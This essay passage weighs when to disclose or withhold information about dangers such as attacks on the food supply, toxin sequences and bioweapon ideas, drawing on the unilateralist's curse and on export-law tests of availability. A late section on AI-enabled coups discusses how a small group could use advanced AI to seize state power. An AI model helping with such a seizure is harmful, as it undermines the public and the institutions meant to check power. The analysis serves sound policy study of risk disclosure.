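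The survey is weaker evidence on whether secrecy works, because respondents, like everyone else, could not see the attacks that secrecy might have prevented. And if terrorists had indeed learned more about American targets, they may have learned some of it from published material.

### When knowing is not enough

Officials can know about a danger for years without having the money, the authority or the motive to deal with it. Shapiro and Siegel give the example of a chemical plant whose owner would have to pay for repairs after an attack but probably not for the neighbours' long-term medical care or the damage to the local economy. The owner will therefore spend less on security than the public would want. Publicity can lead regulators, customers and voters to punish neglect.

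After September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its rules on the kind of assault that guards at nuclear power stations must be able to repel. It left out some weapons described as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought defending against them was too expensive. Everybody involved already knew about the danger, so another private briefing would not have changed much. Shapiro and Siegel say that public reports by government auditors played a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

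They also say that American electricity companies became serious about stockpiling spares for hard-to-replace equipment only after many articles had pointed out the lack of them. The articles may deserve only part of the credit, since a blackout in August 2003 had cut off 50 million people and was itself a strong reason to act. Anderson reports something similar from computer security, where, in his team's long experience, makers kept quiet about flaws and issued fixes only when forced to, for example by television coverage.

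Publicity doesn't always get a problem fixed. Boyd describes how the Government Accountability Office publicised weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive materials in 2003. Its investigators tested the system again four years later and found that the regulator had not fixed them. The regulator suspended the licensing programme only after this second test. In the meantime anyone could read about the weaknesses, so the public bore whatever risk the first report created without any benefit.

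Attention may also fade before the work is complete. Washington, D.C., banned trains carrying deadly chemicals from lines near the city centre after a crash in South Carolina released toxic gas and killed nine people. A court overturned the ban after months of legal argument. A hypothetical disaster will usually hold people's attention for less time than an actual one like this.

Publicity has a different use when many people have to act. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices, hotels and blocks of flats use. Shevlane and Dafoe cite this as an example of a physical vulnerability, which is much harder to fix than a software one. A software maker can send a fix to everyone over the internet, but each building's owner has to hear about a weakness in the locks and pay for the work, and no private letter could reach them all. However, owners who hear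 about the weakness and do nothing are worse off than before it was published.

### The paper on the food supply

In a 2005 paper that Bruce Alberts defended, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled an attack on the American milk supply. The paper is a good test of what defenders gain from a warning. According to Shapiro and Siegel, Wein and Liu presented their findings to government and industry officials months before publication. Wein also wrote about the danger in the *New York Times* in May 2005.

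Shortly before the paper was due to be published, the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal to hold it back. Dairy Foods' *Committed to Security* (2005) quotes Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, calling the paper a "road map for terrorists". McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all* reports that the journal waited four weeks and then published it. By then a national newspaper had already printed the general idea, so withholding the paper could have protected only the details.

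Boyd's objections aside, Alberts's defence that the facts were easy to find online is incomplete. If so, the dairy industry could have found them too, so Alberts would still need to explain what the industry gained from the paper.

The dairy industry said it had gained nothing. In the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association writes that the Food and Drug Administration had raised the scenario with the industry in 2002. Government scientists had studied a version of it as early as the 1950s. Since then, Detlefsen says, processing plants had taken steps that substantially eliminated the threat. Detlefsen also objects to the usual claim that terrorists already know, because the possible attackers include "our own misguided or mentally ill citizens". More than 500 newspapers ran the story, so it must have reached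 some people who would never have read the journal.

Shapiro and Siegel suspect that the plants had not dealt with the problem. They argue that the department's objection makes sense only if it knew the weakness was still there, since nobody can exploit one that no longer exists. This argument is clever but not conclusive, because the department may have been unsure, or may have worried about the slower plants. Publication could also do harm without a successful attack, for instance by prompting hoaxes or, as Detlefsen feared, by scaring people away from milk.

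What followed suggests that milk processors could still do more. According to a study summarised in barfblog's *Responding to bioterror concerns by increasing milk pasteurization temperature*, some processors responded to the analysis by pasteurising milk for longer and at temperatures well above the legal minimum. But Wein and Liu had already briefed the industry, so the change may owe more to the private warning than to the public one.

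The change may also have caused deaths, since the same study estimated that hotter pasteurisation would increase annual deaths from listeriosis, a bacterial infection. A European review, *Listeria monocytogenes contamination of ready‐to‐eat foods and the risk for human health*, gives the likely reason. If the bacteria get into the milk after pasteurisation, they may grow faster when the extra heat has killed their competitors. Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control researcher who wrote for the same Institute of Medicine volume, thought that Wein had greatly underestimated how hard the attack would be. If so, some processors accepted a small but real risk to their customers to prevent something very unlikely. The fourth premise depends on defenders responding sensibly to warnings, which an alarming paper makes harder.

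### A sequence that nobody could check

Keeping information from defenders also has drawbacks. In 2013, researchers withheld the sequence of a new type of botulinum toxin, and the journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin against it. The lack of an antitoxin was as good a reason to give the sequence to every competent laboratory as it was to keep it from attackers.

The researchers had discussed the danger publicly but kept back the technical details, roughly as advocates of openness recommend. But the alarming part of their claim was wrong, and other scientists couldn't easily discover this without the material. Until the correction, any attacker who read the papers would have seen an expert claim that the toxin was untreatable.

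The correction came after other laboratories received the strain, and their findings appeared in print in 2016. It didn't depend on publishing everything to the world, so the case is better evidence against secrecy among defenders than for openness towards everybody. Lewis and colleagues would have favoured at least limited disclosure here, because they saw the worst case as a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe.

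### Telling only the people who can act

Lewis claims that targeted disclosure often brings most of the benefit of publication. The earlier invented example with three types of attacker shows how much of that benefit it needs to bring to be the better choice. In that example, open discussion had to cut the damage from the average attempt by about 18% to break even. If it would cut the damage by 25%, a private warning that reached no attackers would do equally well with a cut of 8%, a third of the public benefit. If open discussion would halve the damage, the private warning would have to bring 78% of the public benefit. So targeted disclosure can be the better choice even if it brings less than most of the benefit, unless publicity would help defenders a great deal.

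Shapiro and Siegel are more doubtful about sharing information selectively, because officials have to know which experts could use it and what those experts need. In one case Wein and another colleague, Manas Baveja, used performance figures from a public website to find a weakness in the fingerprint checks on visitors to the United States. They also found a remedy that would work even if terrorists understood the system. The programme's managers had never considered the weakness, so they had no reason to send the figures to anyone who might spot it.

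That is a strong argument for publishing general data, but it is weaker when somebody already has a particular danger in mind. Shapiro and Siegel accept that a government can then go straight to the site's owner and to experts it has already chosen, who can ask for whatever else they need. People who discuss a danger openly are usually in this position too, since they know what the danger is and can often work out who is responsible for it.

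Even so, defenders may not get the information. By the time of the survey, American agencies had more than 100 labels for information that was sensitive but not secret. Despite a series of presidential orders to share more, officials still complained that they couldn't get what they needed. One local planner said that the lack of information hindered preparations but wouldn't discourage a terrorist.

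A private warning is also more likely to leak as more people receive it. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with 100. Targeted disclosure is therefore much better suited to a danger that one ministry can deal with than to one that needs action from thousands of building owners.

The more serious problem with a private warning is that the recipient can ignore it. Shapiro and Siegel cite a study for the US Congress by John Moteff and Gina Stevens, which found that companies are more willing to tell the government about their weaknesses if the law protects them from liability. But the same protection makes them less likely to fix the weaknesses they report privately.

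One way to add pressure is to warn the responsible people first and publish later. In 2005 the American broadcaster ABC News investigated security at research reactors on 25 university campuses. It gave its findings to the universities and the government six weeks before the programme aired. Boyd approves of this because the universities had time to improve their security, and the broadcast then did little more than embarrass them.

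A deadline doesn't guarantee action. Anderson's team once gave a manufacturer nine months before publishing a flaw, and the manufacturer's departments spent the entire time arguing about which of them was to blame. There is also no good deadline for a danger that would take ten years to fix. A six-week deadline would give attackers almost ten years to use the idea, and a ten-year deadline is unlikely to hurry anybody.

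## Who should decide, and by what test

If nobody acts on a private warning, the speaker still has to decide whether to go public. Many people argue that somebody else will publish the idea soon, so keeping quiet achieves nothing. This version of the argument works even if attackers would never think of the idea themselves, because it depends only on one other person having the idea and being willing to talk.

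### If somebody else will publish anyway

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, but held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, then built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, which would make it futile to hold anything back. They did show that capable people could rebuild the model. But publishing their copy also gave it to people who could never have rebuilt it, which helped make holding the model back futile.

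An example shows why Shevlane and Dafoe want each researcher to ask what the whole field should do. Suppose five research groups have the same idea. All of them would prefer that nobody publish it, but each expects another to do so within a year. If they all act on that expectation, they publish the idea right away, although perhaps none of them would have done so otherwise. They would all keep it to themselves if they asked what the field should do.

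Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that a publication adds little to the existing literature. This position is harder to defend, because researchers can still choose not to publish something new but can't withdraw what is already in print, and repeating what every newspaper has printed adds very little. Rejecting the excuse makes more sense for published ideas that few people have read.

A rule for the field restrains only the people who follow it. If five groups follow it and a sixth will publish next year regardless, the five can delay disclosure by at most a year. Lewis and colleagues think such a delay is worthwhile unless someone else is about to disclose the same information.

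Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, use an invented example to show what delaying discussion could be worth. In it, one weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and everybody will be discussing it in ten years regardless. If everybody discusses it today instead, the world faces the danger for 30 years rather than 20, so this part of the risk rises by half. They mistakenly say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. The increase is 2.5% of the total risk (half of 5%), so a 10% chance of catastrophe would rise to 10.25%, not 12.5%. That could still matter a great deal if enough lives are at stake.

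The example also assumes that nobody ever fixes the problem. Suppose instead that defenders could fix it with 15 years of work.

| When defenders start work | Years of danger if the idea comes out now | Years of danger if it comes out in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 20 |
| When the idea comes out | 15 | 15 |
| Now, after a private warning | 15 | 5 |

If defenders start only when the idea comes out, silence moves the same 15 dangerous years to a later date, when the attack may have become easier. Delay is worth much more if somebody uses it to prepare defenses. It is worth almost nothing if someone else will publish in a month, and then even a small advantage in publishing first could justify it. But Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that publishing first won't necessarily stop the other person from publishing too, and the risks from the two disclosures may add up.

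People are also poor judges of what is imminent. Darwin and Wallace are a standard example of simultaneous discovery, but Darwin had the idea of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, and it went unpublished in that time. The idea seemed obvious to the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley once he heard it. Bakerlee and Alexanian quote his reaction: "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!"

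The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this question in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that he assumed scientists elsewhere could notice the same thing. At first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which by their account set off the British bomb project. He was right that others could have the idea, but he later left the Manhattan Project believing that he had overestimated how close Germany was to using it.

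### One person is enough

Anyone who thinks of a way to cause a catastrophe can publish it without asking the others who have thought of it too. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, the one who most underrates the harm decides for everyone.

Suppose ten people have the same idea, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmless. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one of them speaks. In general, with N people who each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that somebody speaks is

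1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 25 people independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them is. With ten people, each would need to be wrong only about 1% of the time to bring that chance down to 10%.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone wants what is best for the world and errs towards caution as often as towards boldness. The group still publishes too much, because one person can publish even if the other nine keep quiet.

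The 65% figure assumes that the ten people make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same evidence and always went wrong together, the chance would be only 10%. But the model leaves out hindsight bias, which may lead all of them to overestimate how obvious the idea is because they already have it. If this bias raised each person's chance of a mistake from 10% to 20%, the chance that somebody speaks would rise to 89%.

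A speaker who calls an idea obvious is in an awkward position if nobody has published it. If hundreds of people have had the idea, they may have kept quiet because they thought it too dangerous or because they found it too dull to write down. Or far fewer people may have had it than the speaker supposes. The silence is reassuring only if people found the idea too dull.

Bostrom and colleagues compare the unilateralist's curse to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less. Similarly, a speaker can imagine being the most optimistic of everyone who has had the idea, and ask whether publishing would still seem wise. In one of their worked examples, a person deciding alone should go ahead if the benefits seem to exceed the harms at all. If four people could each act, each should go ahead only if the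 benefits seem to exceed the harms by at least a typical error of judgement.

Disclosure is also irreversible, which makes the curse worse. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits and had not, but one person's misjudgement was enough, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

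People who keep quiet can reconsider every year, and any one of them who publishes can't take it back. If each of the ten had a 1% chance per year of wrongly deciding to speak, the chance that at least one would do so within 20 years would be about 87%. Silence can also have permanent effects if people build on a weakness in the meantime. A warning about insecure habits in a new programming language is easy to act on at first, but much harder after people have written programs that way for decades.

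### Asking other people first

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so. The simplest way to apply it is to talk with the others, but telling them the idea may itself be the disclosure in dispute, and the speaker may not know who they are. People can also defer to existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. To show that the curse comes from letting the most optimistic person decide, Bostrom and colleagues also consider letting the tallest person decide, since that person is no more likely than anyone else to be too optimistic.

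These methods make a large difference in the example with ten people. The figures below assume that any expert the ten people consult also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly calling the idea harmless.

| How the ten people decide | Chance that somebody wrongly publishes |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 65% |
| Each asks a different expert, and publishes only if both think it harmless | 10% |
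| Each asks up to three experts, and one approval is enough | 24% |
| The tallest decides for all | 10% |
| They publish only if a majority is in favour | less than 0.1% |

Asking even one other person removes most of the danger, provided that people don't keep asking until somebody says yes.

Requiring unanimous approval creates the opposite problem, because the most cautious person then decides for everyone. Suppose a warning would do more good than harm, but five reviewers must all approve it, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is 41%.

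Scientists have decided together at least once. In a forum post on biological risk, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe how a graduate student in the early 1970s mentioned an experiment her laboratory was considering, and another scientist raised dangers the laboratory had not fully thought through. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different sources. They kept to this until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines. The story supports openness as well as restraint, since nobody could have objected to the experiment if the student had said nothing.

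Not everyone obeys an official decision, however. In 1997 a virus that kills rabbits began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused to allow its use. The authorities believed that farmers had smuggled it in and released it.

### The case for acting alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that people who act alone have done far more good than harm. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Ellsberg, and accept that most people with access to the same documents would presumably have voted against the leak. They concede that the principle of conformity might not have made history better. But they reply that we may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right, and that strong pressure to conform may have kept the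 curse in check in the past.

A commenter on the post gives a better reason to treat Ellsberg as an exception. The curse arises among people who all want the common good but disagree about how to achieve it. Many of those who could have leaked the papers were involved in what the papers revealed, so counting their votes would make little sense. This exception doesn't apply to a biologist whose colleagues have kept quiet about a danger because they fear an attack.

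The post also claims that people already understand the harms in fields such as weapons technology, so altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor. The hydrogen bomb is hard to reconcile with this claim. Bostrom and colleagues note that probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided not to reveal it, before *The Progressive* published an article about it in the belief that nuclear secrecy was harming the public. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asks whether the horsepox work was a similar case, in which one scientist in 100 pursues research that ought to be left alone. Esvelt would rather not argue about whether that project was justified. He thinks the problem is how science is organised, which leaves society increasingly vulnerable to unilateral actions by a few people.

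Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small chances of extreme harm. Open discussion of catastrophes often involves all three. Nothing like a drug trial comes after publication, so the decision to publish is usually the last chance to catch a mistake.

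Asking people to conform also has a drawback that Bostrom and colleagues don't model. A majority vote works well when voters have thought about the matter separately, but people used to deferring to a group may stop thinking for themselves. One commenter on the forum post suggests "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise.

### Whose knowledge is the baseline

People who consult others still need a test for whether an idea is already available. The tests in use give different answers because they take different people's knowledge as the baseline.

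The most permissive test comes from writers on existential risk who favour openness. They advise searching for the idea online, where it has most likely already appeared, and then privately asking one respected scientist whether it is dangerous. This test judges how available an idea is by what has been published and what a specialist knows. Both steps make the idea look more available than it is. Someone who already has the idea knows what to search for, and a specialist may find it too familiar to seem dangerous. Finding a page online also doesn't show who has read it.

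A stricter test, from biosecurity, is whether the idea would be new to a relatively uninformed attacker. Drawing attention to a danger found in an obscure journal would fail this test, even if every expert knew about it. So would writing that a certain technology would be easy to misuse and that nobody seems to be discussing it. It is hard to decide how ignorant the imagined attacker should be. Almost everything is new to a person who knows nothing, but that person usually can't carry out an attack either. The test works best if the imagined attacker is capable but uninventive.

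Bakerlee and Alexanian give newcomers to biosecurity a list of topics that seem safe to discuss because they are already well known. The list includes the mousepox and horsepox papers, which so many people have discussed that one more mention adds little. For anything else, they suggest using an imaginary virus with alarming properties and no biological details. People who use the list don't have to judge what is obvious, but someone has to keep it up to date.

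American export law has a much broader definition of what is already public. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), unclassified technology or software is generally free of these export controls once it is openly available, for instance in a public library, at an open conference or on the internet. Information qualifies if members of the public could get it, even if nobody has. The method in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would easily have counted as published, even though it went almost unnoticed until Hobbs demonstrated it. The rule can also reward the act it is meant to assess, since posting something openly is one way to make it "published".

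The regulation makes an exception for computer files that are ready to load into a machine that makes guns. These files remain controlled even when they are openly available on the internet. The exception suggests that availability is a poor test of whether to control information that removes the need for skill.

The same body of law has a more demanding test for goods and technology that other countries also sell. Under eCFR's *§ 768.7 Procedures*, officials decide whether a country can get enough of a comparable item from foreign sources to make an American restriction ineffective. eCFR's *§ 768.1 Introduction* defines an item as "available-in-fact" to a country that makes it or can get it from a third country. The factors for comparing quality include function, performance and service life. An exporter who claims an item is available abroad must supply credible evidence.

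Few of the people in Boyd's collection could have met that standard, because they would have had to name the attackers they had in mind and show that those attackers could get the idea elsewhere. An expert whose only earlier source is an anonymous forum post would also fail, since the standard requires a source of comparable quality and the expert's warning is more credible than the post.

Even when officials find that an item is available abroad, the president can keep the restriction for six months, and for up to 12 more if talks are making progress. Meanwhile, the government must negotiate with the countries that supply the item, and if it can't end the supply, the restriction lapses. This part of the procedure has no good equivalent for open discussion, because negotiation can't make people forget an idea.

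AI developers make a related comparison when they test whether a model gives uplift. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets one threshold at giving novices meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did. Fixing the date keeps small steps from adding up unnoticed, as the ten articles did in the earlier example. But a test built around novices and known threats mainly measures help with execution. Bakerlee and Alexanian noticed that published tests of AI models up to March 2024 had also focused on known ways to misuse biology rather than on finding new ones.

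### What the experts disagree about

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked biosecurity experts the question and published 11 of their answers, without names, in *Anonymous answers*. The answers show where experienced people disagree, but they are not a poll, because the organisation chose people it trusted.

Expert 9 makes almost exactly this argument for openness, saying that adversaries who can exploit advances in biotechnology are probably clever enough to read the literature, so mentioning a theoretical possibility gives them nothing new, while people without the knowledge or skills will find the idea very hard to use. This overlooks people who could carry out an attack but wouldn't think of it themselves. Expert 11 worries that just acknowledging a possible harm can inspire attackers, and points out that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely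 guarded secret. Expert 11 would disclose such information publicly only when there is no other way to reach the people who need it.

Expert 5 also favours openness, but for a different reason. This expert thinks exciting stories about building a weapon in a garage inspire attackers far more than an honest account of the cost, the obstacles and the likelihood of getting caught. That may well be true of methods that really are hard, but a speaker who debunked only those would point attackers towards the easy ones.

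Some of the disagreement is about facts that nobody knows. Expert 4 says much of the concern is overblown if malicious people are rare or don't try very hard, but admits having no good numbers for this. Expert 1 thinks we underestimate attackers, and concludes that we have to talk about the threats, but without giving recipes or very specific ideas.

The complaints about secrecy are more concrete. When Expert 3 entered the field, they found it surprisingly hard to learn what problem the field was trying to solve. Expert 5 says companies must decide whether an order for DNA is dangerous, although the government won't tell them all the sequences it is worried about. Expert 7 says a few people have used concerns about hazardous information to gain a great deal of influence, and that others can't check their reasoning. Expert 7 doesn't trust these people that far, having seen them make too many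 mistakes on other subjects.

Crawford and colleagues likewise complain that people end conversations by saying "Info hazard!", even about information already available, and keep their reasons secret because those might be hazardous too. The discussion may then move to places with no rules. Secrecy also makes it harder to ask for money. At $500 each, protective respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, and a government would want to know in some detail what they were for.

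Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that the effect on open thinking is "awful", but reply that they have set their own priorities mostly from historical examples, without needing to invent new threats. Expert 7 finds it very hard to set priorities without a detailed picture of the threats. Both sides may be right about their own work, since someone improving ventilation against every airborne disease needs less detail than someone choosing which laboratory techniques to regulate.

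For several of the experts in between, the main decision is whom to tell. Expert 6 would give national security officials the facts in detail, but might not mention deliberate misuse to the general public at all. Expert 2, who works in government, can take sensitive information to people with the power to act on it, and thinks academics need a safe way to do the same. Some people in the field have proposed a telephone line for such questions. If enough people used it, it could largely fill the role of the single expert in the example with ten people.

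### When the people in charge are the danger

Targeted disclosure and deference to institutions both assume that the people in charge are on the defenders' side, which may be false when the danger is a coup. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post that summarises a 2025 report, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, and that the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. A speaker who followed the usual advice would privately warn these same people.

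Such a report could give a powerful person the idea of seizing power. The post's case for preparing early at least partly addresses that worry. Nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power this way, so even powerful leaders have good reason to want safeguards. If they agree on them soon, they can keep one another in check. This requires open discussion, because they can't do so if only some of them know about the danger.

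The post also suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. That is a reason to build safeguards, but it also strengthens the worry, because a detailed description could help a leader see the opportunity. The danger is probably fairly small here. Coups are an ancient idea, and a head of state has advisers who could work out what AI adds to it, whereas most of the officials, soldiers and voters who would have to stop a coup have no such help.

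Some commenters worried that open discussion could make leaders fear that somebody else will use AI to seize power, and so put their own allies in charge of it first. (One commenter replied that only one small group can win such a contest, so cooperating against all coups is safer.) A test of whether attackers already have the idea would miss this harm, because it comes from people who think they are defending themselves.

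### One idea, different verdicts

Suppose a writer has an idea, X, for an attack. A specialist journal mentioned X in one sentence twelve years ago, and about 300 people have read that sentence. Specialists consider the idea trivial, and a hostile state has studied it. About 50,000 people in a related trade have the years of training needed to carry it out, but hardly any of them have thought of it. Another writer plans to publish an article about X in a year.

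| Test | Whose knowledge is the baseline | Verdict on discussing X |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then ask one expert | Whoever has published it, and a specialist | Go ahead |
| US rule on published technology | Anyone who could get hold of the journal | No restriction |
| Foreign availability | Each potential attacker separately | Harmless for the hostile state, harmful for the 50,000 |
| Comparison with existing tools | A novice who has those tools | Go ahead, since novices couldn't carry it out anyway |
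| New to a relatively uninformed attacker | Somebody who doesn't read specialist journals | Keep quiet |
| What the whole field should do | Attackers, without counting what other researchers publish | Keep quiet |
| Whether other disclosure is imminent | Readers of the other writer's article | Wait, since a year is worth having |

(Export law doesn't cover general ideas like X, so its two tests apply only by analogy.)

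The tests that favour going ahead leave out the 50,000 people in the neighbouring trade, who are neither specialists nor novices and who could have read the journal but didn't. If 1% of them read the writer's article, it will reach 500 of them, more people than the journal's sentence reached in 12 years.

Most of the disagreement would disappear if X had been on front pages for the past ten years, because the 50,000 would already know about it. The disagreement would also matter much less if the other article were coming out tomorrow. But the writer has a year to warn whoever could defend against X, and could use part of that time to ask the other writer to wait.
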